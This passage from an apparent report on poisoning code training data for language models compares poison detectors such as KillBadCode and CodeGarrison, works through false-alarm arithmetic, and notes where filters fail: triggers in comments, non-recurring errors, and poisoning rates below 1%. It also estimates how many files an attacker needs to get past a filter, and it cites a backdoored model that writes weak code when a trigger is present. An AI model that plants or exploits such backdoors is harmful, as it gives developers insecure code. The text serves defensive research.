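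When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and then tested CodeGarrison on it, accuracy stayed above 92% for three of the four attacks. For the fourth, the paper gives both 60.9% and 68.6%. The lower figure matches the reported average and is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also gives two sets of scores for ONION, an older detector, so CodeGarrison's advantage over it is either 1 to 5 percentage points or more than 36.

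These attacks rename variables or add unused code to mislead a model about what a program does. A normal-looking function that uses ECB has neither change, so CodeGarrison's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would detect insecure code.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, use the idea that a trigger makes code look less natural. Their method, KillBadCode, needs only about 2,000 clean samples to train a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the three before it. It then works through the suspect dataset in four steps:

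1. It deletes each token in turn and measures whether the rest of the sample becomes more predictable.
2. It adds up these improvements for each distinct token across the whole dataset.
3. It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers.
4. It removes every sample that contains one of them.

The second step matters because honest programmers also use odd names, so an odd name in one file means little unless the same oddity appears across many others.

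Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five kinds of poisoning on datasets for four tasks, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. It detected every poisoned sample, but it also flagged between 0.53% and 23.43% of the clean ones. The paper reports an average of 8.30%, although the 20 individual results average about 6.8%. Speed is not a serious obstacle, because processing the largest dataset, with about 250,000 training samples, took 43 minutes. At that rate, 100 million samples would take about 12 days.

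KillBadCode still caught about 95% of the poison when the attacker chose triggers that fit the surrounding code better. A very common word, "get", looked natural but made a poor trigger because it also appears in 61% of the clean samples.

These are strong results against one kind of attack. KillBadCode doesn't look for triggers in comments, and it depends on the same unusual tokens recurring, so it would find little in Poison Fountain's output, where the confirmed errors never repeated. Sun and colleagues didn't test poisoning rates below 1%, which would be about 40 million of UltraData-Code's 3.98 billion files. A few hundred poisoned files might not push any token into the top ten.

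### False alarms in a large dataset

Suppose a dataset contains 100 million clean files and 1,000 poisoned ones. A detector catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean files. It finds 990 poisoned files and flags 1 million clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. In general, if a share p of the files is poisoned, the detector catches a share r of them, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

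share of alarms that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, f matters far more than r. The published detectors have higher false-alarm rates than the one in the example.

| Detector | False-alarm rate in tests | Clean files flagged out of 100 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 1% | 1 million |
| CodeGarrison | 3.8% | 3.8 million |
| Semgrep | 7.6% | 7.6 million |
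| KillBadCode, reported average | 8.3% | 8.3 million |
| KillBadCode, worst case | 23.4% | 23.4 million |

The rates could be quite different for whole files from GitHub. Improta's samples came from security-focused collections, where false alarms are probably more common, but a whole file has more lines that could match a rule.

People couldn't review so many files, since a million files at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Deleting them automatically is more realistic, since Seed-Coder's team dropped about 10% of its files for quality alone. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the cleaned data found software defects with 61.65% accuracy, compared with 61.90% before cleaning. Losing certain kinds of files is a bigger concern, especially files that handle passwords and encryption.

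A builder could instead have a large language model review only the flagged files. At the grading speed Fujii and colleagues reported, reviewing 7.6 million files would take about 7,100 GPU hours. The model could also rewrite the files. Either approach works only if the model detects the flaw.

False alarms are much less of a problem when a builder already has good reason to suspect a group of repositories. He and colleagues had 1,476 surviving campaign repositories after excluding those that had reached the Trending page or were linked to packages. About 31% of the 1,476 were probably spam or malware. A detector with the same 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10 innocent repositories in this group and find about 450 bad ones. Narrowing the search this way only helps against attackers who leave another clue, such as fake stars.

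Even a good detector misses some poisoned files. If it catches 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset must get 25,000 to the detector. If it catches about 60%, as Semgrep does, 625 would be enough. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attacker facing a 99% filter would need 29 million poisoned tokens, or 0.000029% of a very large corpus.

Tests of the finished model may not reveal what the filters missed. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, a backdoored model wrote code with a particular weakness 90.9% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the rate was 5.8%, compared with 3.4% for the original model. A developer would need about 1,200 programs from each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and would normally have no clean version to compare with.

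### What strict rules would throw away

Strict reputation requirements would exclude many small and new projects, and the SantaCoder experiment suggests that losing them can make a model perform worse. Requiring dependents or long review histories could exclude even more, because exercises, personal scripts and most finished applications have neither.

Builders can use the same evidence in ways that discard less data. When several files are nearly identical, they could keep the copy with the most reliable history, which loses almost no text. They could also train less often on code of doubtful origin, or apply strict rules only to code that handles encryption, logins or payments. Those rules would protect the most sensitive code while removing a modest amount of data. But the training data would then contain fewer examples of such code, so any poisoned file that got through would have more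 influence.

### What developers have disclosed

The developers of open pipelines published a lot about their filters in 2025 and 2026, but little of it concerns poisoning. ByteDance, Hugging Face and Nvidia describe steps that may catch some poisoned data, but present them as privacy or quality measures.

It is harder to establish what the developers of closed models do. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the model's pre-training data only as "a general purpose data corpus", which doesn't reveal where the code came from. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that the European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and criticises the official template for these summaries. Even a complete list of sources wouldn't show how a developer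 had screened them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep their filters confidential, because attackers who know how a filter works can design poison to pass it. A developer that says nothing about its filters may therefore still have them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still catches them. A developer could publish the share of samples caught without revealing how the filter works, though the figure would be less informative if the samples were unrealistic. For a tougher test, they propose exercises organised by the US government in which security companies try to poison leading models.
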